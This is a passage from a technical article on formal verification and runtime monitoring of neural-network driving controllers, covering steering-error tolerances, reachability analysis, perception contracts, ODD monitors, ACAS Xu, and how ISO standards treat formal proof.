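The next step is to find which steering error uses up this room. Let $v$ be the speed, $L$ the distance between the front and rear axles, and $\Delta\delta$ a constant error in the steering angle. For small angles, the error turns the car at a rate of $v\,\Delta\delta / L$. After $t$ seconds the car points $v\,\Delta\delta\, t / L$ away from the right direction, and it moves sideways at $v$ times that angle. Adding up this sideways motion over $T$ seconds gives

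$$y(T) = \int_0^T \frac{v^2}{L}\,\Delta\delta\; t\, dt = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Ghalan and colleagues set $T$ to 1.85 seconds. With a speed of 8.94 m/s and 3.005 metres between the axles, the largest tolerable error is

$$\Delta\delta = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147 \text{ radians} \approx 0.84^\circ$$

As a fraction of the networks' 70-degree steering limit, the tolerance is 0.84/70, or 0.0120.

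The 1.85 seconds is the reaction horizon, which stands for how long a steady error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. The researchers fitted it to the highway, using the steering bias at which laps there began to fail, rather than deriving it from physics. They then applied it unchanged to the arterial. The highway verdicts stay the same across a range of horizons in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest, and that range includes the roughly 1.5 seconds that human drivers take to react to a surprise.

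Speed matters more because the tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 100 km/h, the top speed in the lane-keeping feature's ODD, the same formula and horizon allow an error of only 0.09 degrees. A proof at 20 mph therefore can't support a claim about the whole permitted speed range.

### One bound for 133 positions

The verifier examines one position for every eighth steering command, or about every 14 metres, which gives 133 positions on the arterial. At each position it cuts the range of strengths into 16 pieces and uses CROWN to bound the difference $\Delta_p$ between the steering on the blended picture and the steering on the clear one. The number of pieces matters, since with only four pieces one bound came out at 1.07 times the tolerance. The network passes if the average over the lap stays within the tolerance for every choice of strengths:

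$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_{133}} \left| \frac{1}{133} \sum_{p=1}^{133} \Delta_p(s_p) \right| \le 0.0120$$

The strength may differ from one position to the next. Ghalan and colleagues emphasise that ten possible strengths at each position would give $10^{133}$ combinations, too many to test by driving, whereas computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is. Each position contributes to the average separately, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. Testing ten strengths at each of 133 positions takes only 1,330 runs of the network and no driving. The verifier adds coverage of the strengths between those ten.

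### Do the proofs agree with the drives?

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane's centre, in metres, and whether the verifier could prove that the average error stays within the tolerance.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 | 0.40; proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
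| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 | 0.11; proved | 0.26; proved | 0.16; proved |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 | 0.59; not proved | 0.30; not proved | 0.67; proved |

The four clear cases need no proof, because the method measures every error relative to the clear picture. Of the other twelve verdicts, ten match how the car drove. The other two are for the mixed-trained arterial network, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but got no proof for either condition, so the method never approved a network that left its lane.

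Ten matches out of twelve is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers verified a mixed-trained network only after it had driven successfully in all four conditions, so six of the twelve drives were certain to succeed. A simple rule, that a network can drive only in the conditions it trained on, gets eleven of the twelve right. The rule fails only for the clear-trained highway network in fog, where the verifier correctly predicted success. That is a real achievement, but it is a single case. The verdicts also matched all six drives on the highway, where the researchers had fitted the horizon, but only four of the six on the arterial.

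The verification results for the arterial road also bear little relation to how well the car drove. In low sun, the mixed-trained network was verified even though it let the car drift almost as far from the centre as the available room allowed. At night, it kept the car closer to the centre than in clear conditions, but verification failed.

Loose bounds didn't cause these two refusals. Ghalan and colleagues found specific patterns of strength along the road for which the network's average error reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. No constant strength pushes the error past the tolerance in either case, and the simulator applies a constant strength to the whole lap. Fog can be patchy on a real road, but conditions don't alternate between day and night every 14 metres. A more realistic set would limit how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions.

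### Failures at strengths that nobody drove

The clear-trained network's average error on the arterial was 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 times in full-strength low sun, so the network would have passed a check of the full-strength pictures alone in both conditions. The error was larger at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60. The car had left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure was "between the test cases".

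However, those laps took place at full strength, where the computed error was within the tolerance. A worse error at another strength can't by itself explain why the car failed at full strength. The clear-trained highway network also left its lane in low sun, although its computed error stays within the tolerance at every constant strength. In at least three of the five failing cases, then, the refusal matched the outcome, but the computed error at the driven strength doesn't explain the failure.

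Averaging over the lap could be part of the reason. Suppose a network's steering error is five times the tolerance on one bend and zero everywhere else. By the formula above, the car leaves its lane after 0.83 seconds. If the bend covers one of the 133 positions, it adds only about 0.04 times the tolerance (5/133) to the average. Errors to the left on one half of the lap can also cancel errors to the right on the other half. The researchers had tried judging each network by its worst single picture, but this rejected networks that drive well. An average over about two seconds would fit the derivation better than either the lap average or the worst picture, but it would need pictures taken much less than 14 metres apart.

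Another possible reason is that the verifier uses only one camera position at each point along the road. Once an error pushes the car sideways, the camera is in a position that the proof doesn't cover, and the network may steer worse from there. The horizon of 1.85 seconds has to account for all of this feedback. The fog result also depends heavily on the horizon. If it were 0.02 seconds shorter, the error of 1.01 would fall within the tolerance.

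A blend at 0.41 need not look like thinner fog, either. Suppose the full-strength picture shows fog with 150 metres of visibility. By the standard fog equation, a patch of road 20 metres away in the blend has the contrast it would have in fog with about 410 metres of visibility, while a patch 60 metres away has the contrast it would have with visibility of about 530 metres. No uniform fog produces both. A half-strength night picture looks even stranger because, unlike a picture of real dusk, it superimposes a sunlit road on one lit by headlights.

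CARLA can produce thinner fog directly, so it would be straightforward to test whether the car drives worse in it than in thick fog. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test intermediate strengths this way. Until then, their results give good reason to examine a whole range of strengths, but they are weaker evidence about what happens within that range.

The researchers made sixteen more mixed-trained networks for the arterial and put them through 83 laps under a stricter standard. None passed, so the trouble there doesn't seem specific to one network. Even the large teacher used 70 to 77 percent of the available room in fog. Road type and geometry are ODD attributes in ISO 34503, and the experiment shows why a manufacturer can't assume that a proof for fog on one type of road carries over to another.

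### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis analyzes the car's motion directly, without a fitted horizon. It starts from a set of possible states, such as all combinations of speed and distance within certain ranges. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the verifier computes a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, then repeats the calculation from that set. Together, these sets form a tube around all possible paths. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the car is safe for as many steps as the tube covers.

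A car might be 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle and travelling at 6 to 6.4 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the distance is at least $6 - 0.64 = 5.36$ metres and at most $8 - 0.6 = 7.4$ metres. The verifier bounds how hard the network could brake anywhere in the original ranges, uses this to calculate the new range of speeds, and then repeats the process from the new ranges. Like the bounds inside a network, these ranges include some combinations of values that can't occur, and the excess can grow with every step.

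*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to cruise control. The method changes a neural controller where it is unsafe and then verifies the result. In every run, the set of reachable states stopped growing within 200 steps. Further steps can't reach any new states, so the proof holds for unlimited time. This is much stronger than a claim about one lap, but it assumes that the car ahead drives at constant speed and that there are no other vehicles.

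A common benchmark makes the task harder by having the car ahead brake abruptly. In the version in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), the two cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at roughly 110 km/h. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the controller has five layers of 20 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the desired speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. A proof about this controller doesn't cover the effects of fog, because the controller receives the true values whatever the weather.

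Tools for this kind of problem compete every year, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round. The networks in the competition have been small. In the 2023 round, they generally had a few dozen units and at most six layers, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

### Putting a model of the camera in the loop

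When a controller takes images as input, an image generator can replace the camera in the analysis, as in the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues (2021) connected a generator to a controller so that reachability analysis could treat the two as one small controller. They proved that a taxiing aircraft would stay on the runway and steer towards its centre, but only for images that the generator can produce.

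Cai and colleagues extended the method to emergency braking. A car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s, and must stop before hitting it. They divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of them. The verifier proved 2,669 cells safe and left the remaining 3,868 undecided.

Rounding causes most of the undecided cells. After each analysis, the method expands the possible states to whole cells, each 0.6 metres long. A car moving at less than 0.3 m/s covers under 2 centimetres in one 0.05-second control step, but the analysis allows it to move a whole cell closer. At that rate, it could cross the full 60 metres in about five seconds. Because of this, the researchers couldn't prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time. Joining three steps into one larger network reduced the rounding and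 produced the 2,669 proofs.

Reducing the controller's rate from 20 commands a second to 5 left only 3.5 percent of the cells undecided, because the car moves further between roundings. The slower rate also made slightly more cells unsafe in simulation, so the share of proved cells is a poor guide to which design is safer.

Image generators often take random numbers as extra inputs to make their pictures more varied. The verifier has to allow for every value of these numbers, which widens the bounds. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random inputs, so that each state produces exactly one picture. It also trains the generator to make the controller respond as it does to the original picture, which addresses the fault that ruled out the fog equation in the steering study. But this partly fits the generator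 to one controller, so engineers would have to check the generator again whenever they retrain that controller.

This was tested on a simulated car in CARLA that starts braking at 6 to 6.4 m/s, 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle. Over two seconds, the car must never collide and must end up within 3.5 metres of the vehicle. The analysis allowed for a range of brake strengths. After 800 seconds of computation, 55.55 percent of the starting set was still undecided, the best result among eight methods. The images caused about 78 percent of the looseness in the bounds, and the car's motion caused the rest.

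Geng and colleagues state that their proofs hold only for the loop that includes the generator. They compared the car's path in that loop with its path when the controller received recorded simulator pictures, and the difference averaged 4.45 percent of the range of each state variable. This result is encouraging, but it comes from 20 starting points and doesn't bound the difference for all possible ones. They also expect the generator to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting, which many ODDs include.

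### Dividing the proof between perception and control

In many vehicles, one network estimates where the lane or the car ahead is, and conventional software decides how to steer and brake. The proof can then have two parts, joined by a perception contract. For each true state $x$, the contract gives a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of it:

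$$h(x, e) \in M(x), \qquad f(x, g(z)) \in R \ \text{ for every } z \in M(x)$$

Here $h$ is the perception system, $e$ the environment, $g$ the controller, $f$ the motion of the car and $R$ a set of safe states. The first condition, conformance, requires the perception system's error to stay within the contract in every permitted environment. The second, correctness, requires the controller to keep the car safe with any estimate the contract allows. If both hold for every state in $R$, a car that starts in $R$ stays there indefinitely.

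In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built such a contract for lane keeping. Their simulated electric car drives at a constant 2.8 m/s (about 10 km/h) on straight roads with no other traffic, by day and at dawn. They divided the car's possible sideways positions and headings into cells and computed, for each cell, how wrong the lane estimate could be without making the car's deviation grow. They formally verified this part, including the controller's code.

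Hsieh and colleagues could only measure how often the estimates from LaneNet, a lane-detection network, fell within the permitted error. In several cells of the state space, more than 90 percent did. Near the centre of the lane, the permitted error shrank almost to zero, because a car that is already centred can hardly avoid drifting a little. This drift is harmless on the road, but it leaves the proof incomplete in the states where the car spends most of its time. They also warn against reading the 90 percent as a probability of driving safely, because their test images don't reflect how often each situation occurs in real driving.

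The method could help a manufacturer choose an ODD. More of the estimates fell within the permitted error when the tests covered only two-lane roads than when they also covered four-lane and six-lane roads. A manufacturer could compare other conditions in the same way and exclude those in which the network breaks the contract too often.

Miao and colleagues show what happens when the contract fails. They simulated a car following another vehicle and keeping to its lane in 54 scenarios, which combined three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them when it used the true distances and angles, but when it used estimates from neural networks, it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog or rain.

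They then added a correction that works out which states could have produced the current estimate and acts on the most dangerous of them. This fixed 33 of the 45 scenarios, and those drives took only 2.8 percent longer on average. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the set that the correction considered. The guarantee requires that set to always contain the true state, but the researchers had learned it from data, and it contained the true state in 91.2 percent of their test cases.

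Formal verification of the network could in principle supply the missing part. The contract already states the property to prove, that the estimate stays within the permitted error, and the proof wouldn't need a fitted reaction horizon. But the verifier would have to prove this for every image the ODD allows in each state, which brings back the specification problem.

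## Can the car tell whether it is inside its verified region?

Suppose a manufacturer has proved that its steering network behaves well in fog when visibility is at least 150 metres. If visibility falls to 100 metres and the sensors miss the change, the car may drive on in conditions the proof doesn't cover. ISO 34503 excludes monitoring, and regulators require it but don't specify how accurate it must be, so engineers largely have to design the run-time check themselves. Sun (2022) found in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* that existing research neither expressed the ODD directly in numbers nor offered a general way to monitor systems that depend on machine learning.

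### Checking the conditions and checking the input

A condition monitor estimates the ODD attributes, for example visibility from a fog sensor and road type from a map. It then tests whether the estimate $\hat c$ lies in the ODD. An input test looks at the numbers $x$ that the network is about to process and tests whether they lie in the verified region $V$:

$$\hat c \in \text{ODD}, \qquad x \in V$$

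The proof applies only when $x$ is in $V$. A manufacturer that monitors only the conditions therefore assumes that its estimates are right and that every permitted condition produces inputs inside $V$. If the verified region covers ordinary pictures of dual carriageways in fog down to 150 metres, the results might be:

| Situation | Condition monitor | Input test |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility 200 m, clean lens | Inside | Inside |
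| Visibility 200 m, mud on the lens | Inside | Outside |
| Motorway that looks like a dual carriageway | Outside | Inside |
| Visibility 140 m, but the fog sensor reads 154 m | Inside | Outside |

The network may still steer well with mud on the lens, but the proof no longer shows that it will. The proof about steering does hold on the motorway, even though the feature is not permitted to operate there.

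If the region is a box, the input test takes very little computing: the car compares each of its 7,056 numbers with two limits. The trouble is that real pictures seldom pass. Suppose that camera noise leaves each number within its limits 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are within their limits is

$$0.999^{7{,}056} \approx 0.0009$$

so the test would reject more than 999 pictures in 1,000. A region made of blends between clear and foggy pictures causes a different problem. To test whether some strength of fog reproduces the current picture, the car needs the clear picture from the same position, which it can't take while it is in fog. Cheng and colleagues avoided both problems by checking values inside Audi's network against the ranges they had recorded on one motorway, but very different pictures can produce values within those ranges.

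### An aircraft system that can run the test

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the verification experiments, is much easier to monitor. Pagetti (2023) describes its ODD as predefined ranges of inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

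The original design looks up this advice in a table that needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The most widely used set has 45 small networks with five inputs each, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which proposes a way to compress the table without neural networks.

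Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined networks with part of the table. Their design works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table.
2. For each box, try to prove that the network gives only advice that the table gives at one of the corners.
3. Wherever the proof fails, store the box and its part of the table.
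4. In flight, use the table inside the stored boxes and the network everywhere else.

The researchers considered only horizontal manoeuvres and fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. That left three dimensions and 304,000 boxes. Letting both speeds vary would have produced 121 times as many, or 36.8 million. They first checked every box with a fast method based on linear bounds, then used exact solvers on the boxes it left undecided.

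*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases. The networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, and the stored parts of the table took up 162 and 39 kilobytes. A box passes only if the network's advice is acceptable everywhere inside it, so the agreement rates don't measure the share of boxes with a proof. With the table as a backup, the system gives acceptable advice throughout the three-dimensional domain.

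The proof has two limits. It doesn't cover every case, because Damour and colleagues chose speeds that are the worst case only "most of the time". And when the table's advice differs between the corners of a box, as it does in 13 percent of boxes, any of that advice counts as acceptable throughout the box.

In ACAS Xu, the condition monitor and the input test are the same test, because the network receives the same numbers that define the ODD. The system finds the right box by locating a position on three scales. A false distance measurement would still mislead it. The input space of a steering network with 7,056 inputs has far too many dimensions to divide into boxes this way.

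The aircraft also has a much better backup than a car does. If the verifier fails to prove that a safe box is safe, the aircraft uses the table there and still gets good advice, though this takes a few more bytes of memory. No table lists the right steering angle for every picture, so a car that leaves its verified region has to slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

Christensen and colleagues built newer versions for simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. Their networks reproduce at least 97 percent of the table, and small lookup tables correct the rest. This makes the horizontal system almost 1,000 times smaller and the vertical one more than 10 times smaller. However, they checked each point on a grid instead of proving a property for whole boxes. The guarantee covers a state between two grid points only if the system first rounds it to one of them.

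### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

Nobody has a complete table of correct behaviour for a car with cameras. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, instead treat the driving system as a black box and learn which measurements tend to precede a failure. They use "ODD" to mean the conditions in which the system turns out to be safe, whereas a manufacturer's ODD is the set of conditions the manufacturer has declared.

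The formal definition, which Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates, concerns sequences of measurements. Let $\tau$ be everything that has happened so far, including what the sensors can't measure, and let $\text{obs}(\tau)$ be the measurements it produces. With a prediction horizon of $d$ steps, the ODD is

$$\{\, \sigma : \text{every } \tau \text{ with } \text{obs}(\tau) = \sigma \text{ stays safe for } d \text{ more steps} \,\}$$

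This is very strict. If one bizarre but possible history fits the measurements and ends in a crash, the whole sequence is outside the ODD. The learning method therefore looks for the monitor that minimises

$$\text{false alarms} + w \times \text{missed exits}$$

where the weight $w$ expresses how much worse a missed exit is than a false alarm.

In the group's 2023 driving experiment, a network estimated the car's distance from the lane centre, and a conventional controller steered accordingly. The researchers trained the network on 99,000 pictures from a limited range of weather and times of day. When the monitor raised an alarm, a second controller took over, using the car's true position from the simulator.

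Torfah and Seshia trained one monitor on 50 simulations of 500 steps each, with random weather, times of day and lanes. Each training example contained 15 steps of measurements, such as rainfall, cloud cover, the sun's angle, radar readings, upcoming junctions and the car's own commands. Its label recorded whether the car left its lane or hit something 10 steps later. The software used these examples to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the rain is heavier than a certain level. Torfah and Seshia also describe a refinement loop that adds the monitor's mistakes in new simulations to the training examples.

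With enough independent examples, such a monitor carries a statistical guarantee. If $L_M$ is its error rate and $L_{\text{best}}$ that of the best possible tree of the same kind, then

$$\Pr\left(L_M - L_{\text{best}} \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the monitor's error rate is within one percentage point of the best tree's. But the best tree may be poor, perhaps because the measurements leave out what causes the failures. The error rate is also an average over simulated drives, so it can hide failures in rare conditions.

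The researchers then trained 100 trees and combined 10 to 100 of them, either by majority vote or by picking the most promising one in further tests. Larger sets of trees misclassified less often. The researchers also proved an upper limit on the expected error of the majority vote, but this limit is always at least $2(L_{\text{best}} + \varepsilon + \delta)$. The guarantee for a single tree already implies an expected error of at most $L_{\text{best}} + \varepsilon + \delta$, so the evidence for voting comes from the experiment.

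Cluitmans applied the framework to a simulated car that had to avoid a parked car and braked at every alarm. In a simple scenario, very few collisions remained and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex scenarios, the monitor overfitted the training data and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. Cluitmans also counted late alarms, because a monitor can predict a collision correctly but too late for the car to avoid it by braking. The overall alarm rate includes both necessary and unnecessary alarms, which are hard to separate because braking changes the outcome.

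### Drawing a boundary around recorded data

Torfah and Seshia's method needs simulated failures to learn from. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* starts from recorded conditions and draws the ODD around them. Each recorded point $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{i,k})^2}{s_{i,k}^2}\right)$$

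Here $k$ runs over the attributes and $s_{i,k}$ is the kernel's width. The affinity of a new condition combines all the kernels:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold $\zeta$.

Suppose a car has recorded visibilities of only 200 and 240 metres, and that each kernel is 20 metres wide. At 220 metres, both kernels have the value 0.61, so the affinity is $1 - 0.39^2$, or about 0.85. At 160 metres, the affinity is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would accept 220 metres and reject 160, although the lane-keeping feature's declared ODD allows both.

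The method chooses kernel widths from the typical distance between neighbouring records and narrows the kernels of isolated points. It sets the threshold from a tolerated rate of false exclusion. The engineers hold back some valid records and calculate their affinities. With 999 held-back records and a tolerated rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest affinity. A further record from the same source has at most a 10 percent chance of falling below it. In tests with tolerated rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent, the observed rates stayed close to these values. The procedure doesn't limit false inclusion, the acceptance of conditions that should be excluded.

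For false inclusion, the paper shows that, under stated assumptions, the total volume on which the calculated and true regions disagree shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. In a two-dimensional test on a domain 10 units across, the calculated region eventually extended 3.4 units beyond the true boundary with fixed widths, but only 0.1 units with widths that adapted to the data. In a five-dimensional test with 1,000 records, however, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86 percent of the points outside the true region.

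The team tested the method on the simplified vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems, using 622,110 records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. The correct ODDs were known, so they could check the monitor on a million test points for each system. More than 99 percent of the points it accepted were inside the correct ODD. But at a tolerated exclusion rate of 10 percent, it accepted only 59 percent of the valid points for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one. These figures are compatible with the 10 percent rate because that rate applies to new records from the same source, and many of the test points were valid combinations missing from the recorded data.

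In a further test, the researchers removed all records of aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The smallest convex shape around the remaining records wrongly included 54.7 percent of test points from this gap. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2 percent, which fell to 0.55 percent after the researchers marked the removed records as outside and narrowed the nearby kernels.

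The resulting ODD describes the conditions in which engineers have recorded data, but it doesn't prove that the network is safe in them. If cars recorded many hours of foggy nights and the network steered badly throughout, foggy nights would still lie inside the ODD unless someone marked those records as outside. Safe conditions that nobody recorded would lie outside it. A manufacturer could use the affinity to detect unfamiliar conditions, but would need separate evidence, such as a verified region, about how the network behaves in familiar ones.

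### When the measurements are uncertain

A monitor usually has only imperfect estimates of the conditions. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes that the monitor consider every situation that could have produced the current measurements, weight the risk of each by its probability, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. His example is an aircraft about to land while its camera system tries to locate vehicles on the ground.

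The method also suits the faulty fog sensor. Suppose that it reads 154 metres and that, given its known errors, the true visibility is above 150 metres with a probability of 70 percent. If the risk of leaving the lane in the next minute is 0.1 percent above that limit and 2 percent below it, the expected risk is

$$0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.0067$$

With a threshold of 0.5 percent, the monitor would raise an alarm even though the reading lies inside the ODD. The result depends on the assumed probabilities, which must come from data.

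Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine a neural network's uncertainty with the state of its surroundings. Their example is a self-parking car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They first work backwards from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, to the conditions that could contribute to it. They then connect these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another. As the car drives, current measurements update these probabilities to estimate how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

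This could help when the detector is confident but wrong, because a fog sensor provides evidence that doesn't come from the detector. But the bands in the example are coarse. One fog band runs from 60 to 244 metres of visibility, so the estimate couldn't be used to enforce a limit of 150 metres.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the ODD's boundaries with decision trees trained on simulations. Some of the published rules look wrong. If the rules use the same units as the table of bands, one of them places visibility above 2,615 metres outside the ODD but thicker fog inside it, at a particular combination of heavy rain, speed and light. Such a pattern probably reflects the particular simulations rather than real danger, so engineers should review learned rules before a car relies on them.

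### How much do false alarms and missed exits cost?

Suppose that the lane-keeping feature truly leaves its ODD once every 100 hours, that it checks the conditions once a second, and that every alarm leads to a stop. Suppose too that an unnecessary stop causes a serious crash one time in a million and a missed exit one time in a thousand. A missed exit is then as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which gives a reason to set $w$ to 1,000. Three possible settings of the monitor compare as follows over 10,000 hours, in which 100 real exits occur:

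| Setting | False alarms | Missed exits | Expected serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 3,600 | 1 | 0.0046 |
| Moderate | 1,800 | 2 | 0.0038 |
| Tolerant | 360 | 10 | 0.0104 |

The sensitive setting raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000, yet false alarms still outnumber real exits by 36 to 1. This setting misses the fewest exits, but the moderate setting leads to fewer crashes overall. The 10 percent false exclusion rate used in the aviation test would be too high here, because it would reject about 360 valid readings an hour. Setting the rate at one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-out records, which would have to come from many different drives.

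Requiring several bad readings in a row would remove many brief false alarms, but it would also delay the real ones. Delay is a serious problem when conditions are getting worse. Suppose that the car is travelling at 80 km/h while visibility falls by one metre every second. Its monitor averages visibility over the past minute, as in the earlier example, so the average is 30 seconds behind the true value. If the person on board then has 10 seconds to take over and doesn't respond, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes another 11 seconds. By the time the car stops, visibility has fallen from the limit of 150 metres to

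$$150 - 1 \times (30 + 10 + 11) = 99 \text{ metres}$$

A learned monitor that predicts 10 steps ahead would warn too late. At five steps a second, it would give two seconds of warning, but the handover and braking take 21 seconds.

The manufacturer could raise the alarm when the average falls to 201 metres, so that the car stops before true visibility falls to 150. The feature would then be unavailable in steady fog with 170 metres of visibility, where it works well. The manufacturer could instead prove that the steering network behaves well down to 99 metres and keep the declared limit at 150. The verified region would then extend beyond the ODD and cover the conditions the car meets while it detects the fog and stops.

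This margin would cover only the steering. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, a car at 80 km/h needs at least 143 metres of visibility to brake for an obstacle, so it would have to slow down well before the average reached 150. A shorter averaging period would help, but it would make the readings noisier and cause more false alarms.

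## What place do safety standards give to formal proof?

A manufacturer can include a proof about its steering network in its safety case, but none of the main road-vehicle standards requires one. Engineers already prove properties of conventional car software, and the standards provide for this, but the guidance on neural networks is much looser. Aviation regulators have linked evidence about a network to its ODD more explicitly, although they haven't yet finished a method for certifying neural networks.

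### Proof for conventional car software

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers give each safety-related item an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the standard's tables mark each development method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. The 2011 table of methods for verifying a software unit, reproduced in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), includes formal verification alongside walk-throughs, inspections and static code analysis.

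NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes how a company can use proof under the 2018 edition. Engineers write a requirement as a contract in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. For example, a function that sets a car's target speed might have a contract that limits its result to 100 km/h. The tool GNATprove proves that the code satisfies the contract for every possible input. NVIDIA exempts proven code from its usual limit on complexity, because the proof already deals with the errors that complexity tends to cause. The company can decide where to use formal notations, since ISO recommends them but doesn't highly recommend them.

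A neural network doesn't fit this process. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, and its behaviour comes from the weights. In the Collins Aerospace presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) points out that neither the weights nor the lines of code can be traced to particular requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a single input image may run all of it. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

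### ISO/PAS 8800 and the two input spaces

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends both of those standards to AI in road vehicles. It gives principles for arguing that a particular AI system is safe. ISO decided against detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly. The verification chapter has sections on testing components, integrating them and comparing virtual with physical tests, but none devoted to formal proof.

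*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements. These include the safety requirements that the rest of the vehicle places on it, the definition of its input space, and weaknesses discovered in operation.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes the input space of an example network that detects traffic signs in two ways. The semantic input space is an ODD written in the structure of ISO 34503, and the syntactic input space covers the camera's data, such as image size and resolution.

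Hawkins starts from an allowed number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this and other assumptions, he derives a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. He then turns the safety requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines how reliably the network finds signs with how accurately it locates them. The network must reach this score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

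A data set connects these conditions to actual images, and Hawkins asks for samples of every viable combination. The levels he lists give

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. With 43 types of sign there are 74,304 cases, more than the roughly 52,000 images in his data set. Some combinations can't occur, and he fills gaps with synthetic images. But "medium" fog is a label and not a range of visibility, so even a data set with every combination could leave large gaps between levels.

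Hawkins checks fog with the DeepCert method from the speed-sign experiments, which he describes as providing both test evidence and formal verification evidence. He reports that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. The score is an average over a set of pictures, so it doesn't show that the network detects the sign in every picture. The visibility that corresponds to a given haze strength also depends on the distance to the sign. By the standard fog equation, haze of 0.5 means visibility of about 350 metres if the sign is 80 metres away, but about 86 metres if it is 20 metres away. If the ODD allowed fog with visibility as low as 150 metres, the network would have to cope with haze of 0.80 at the required distance of 80 metres.

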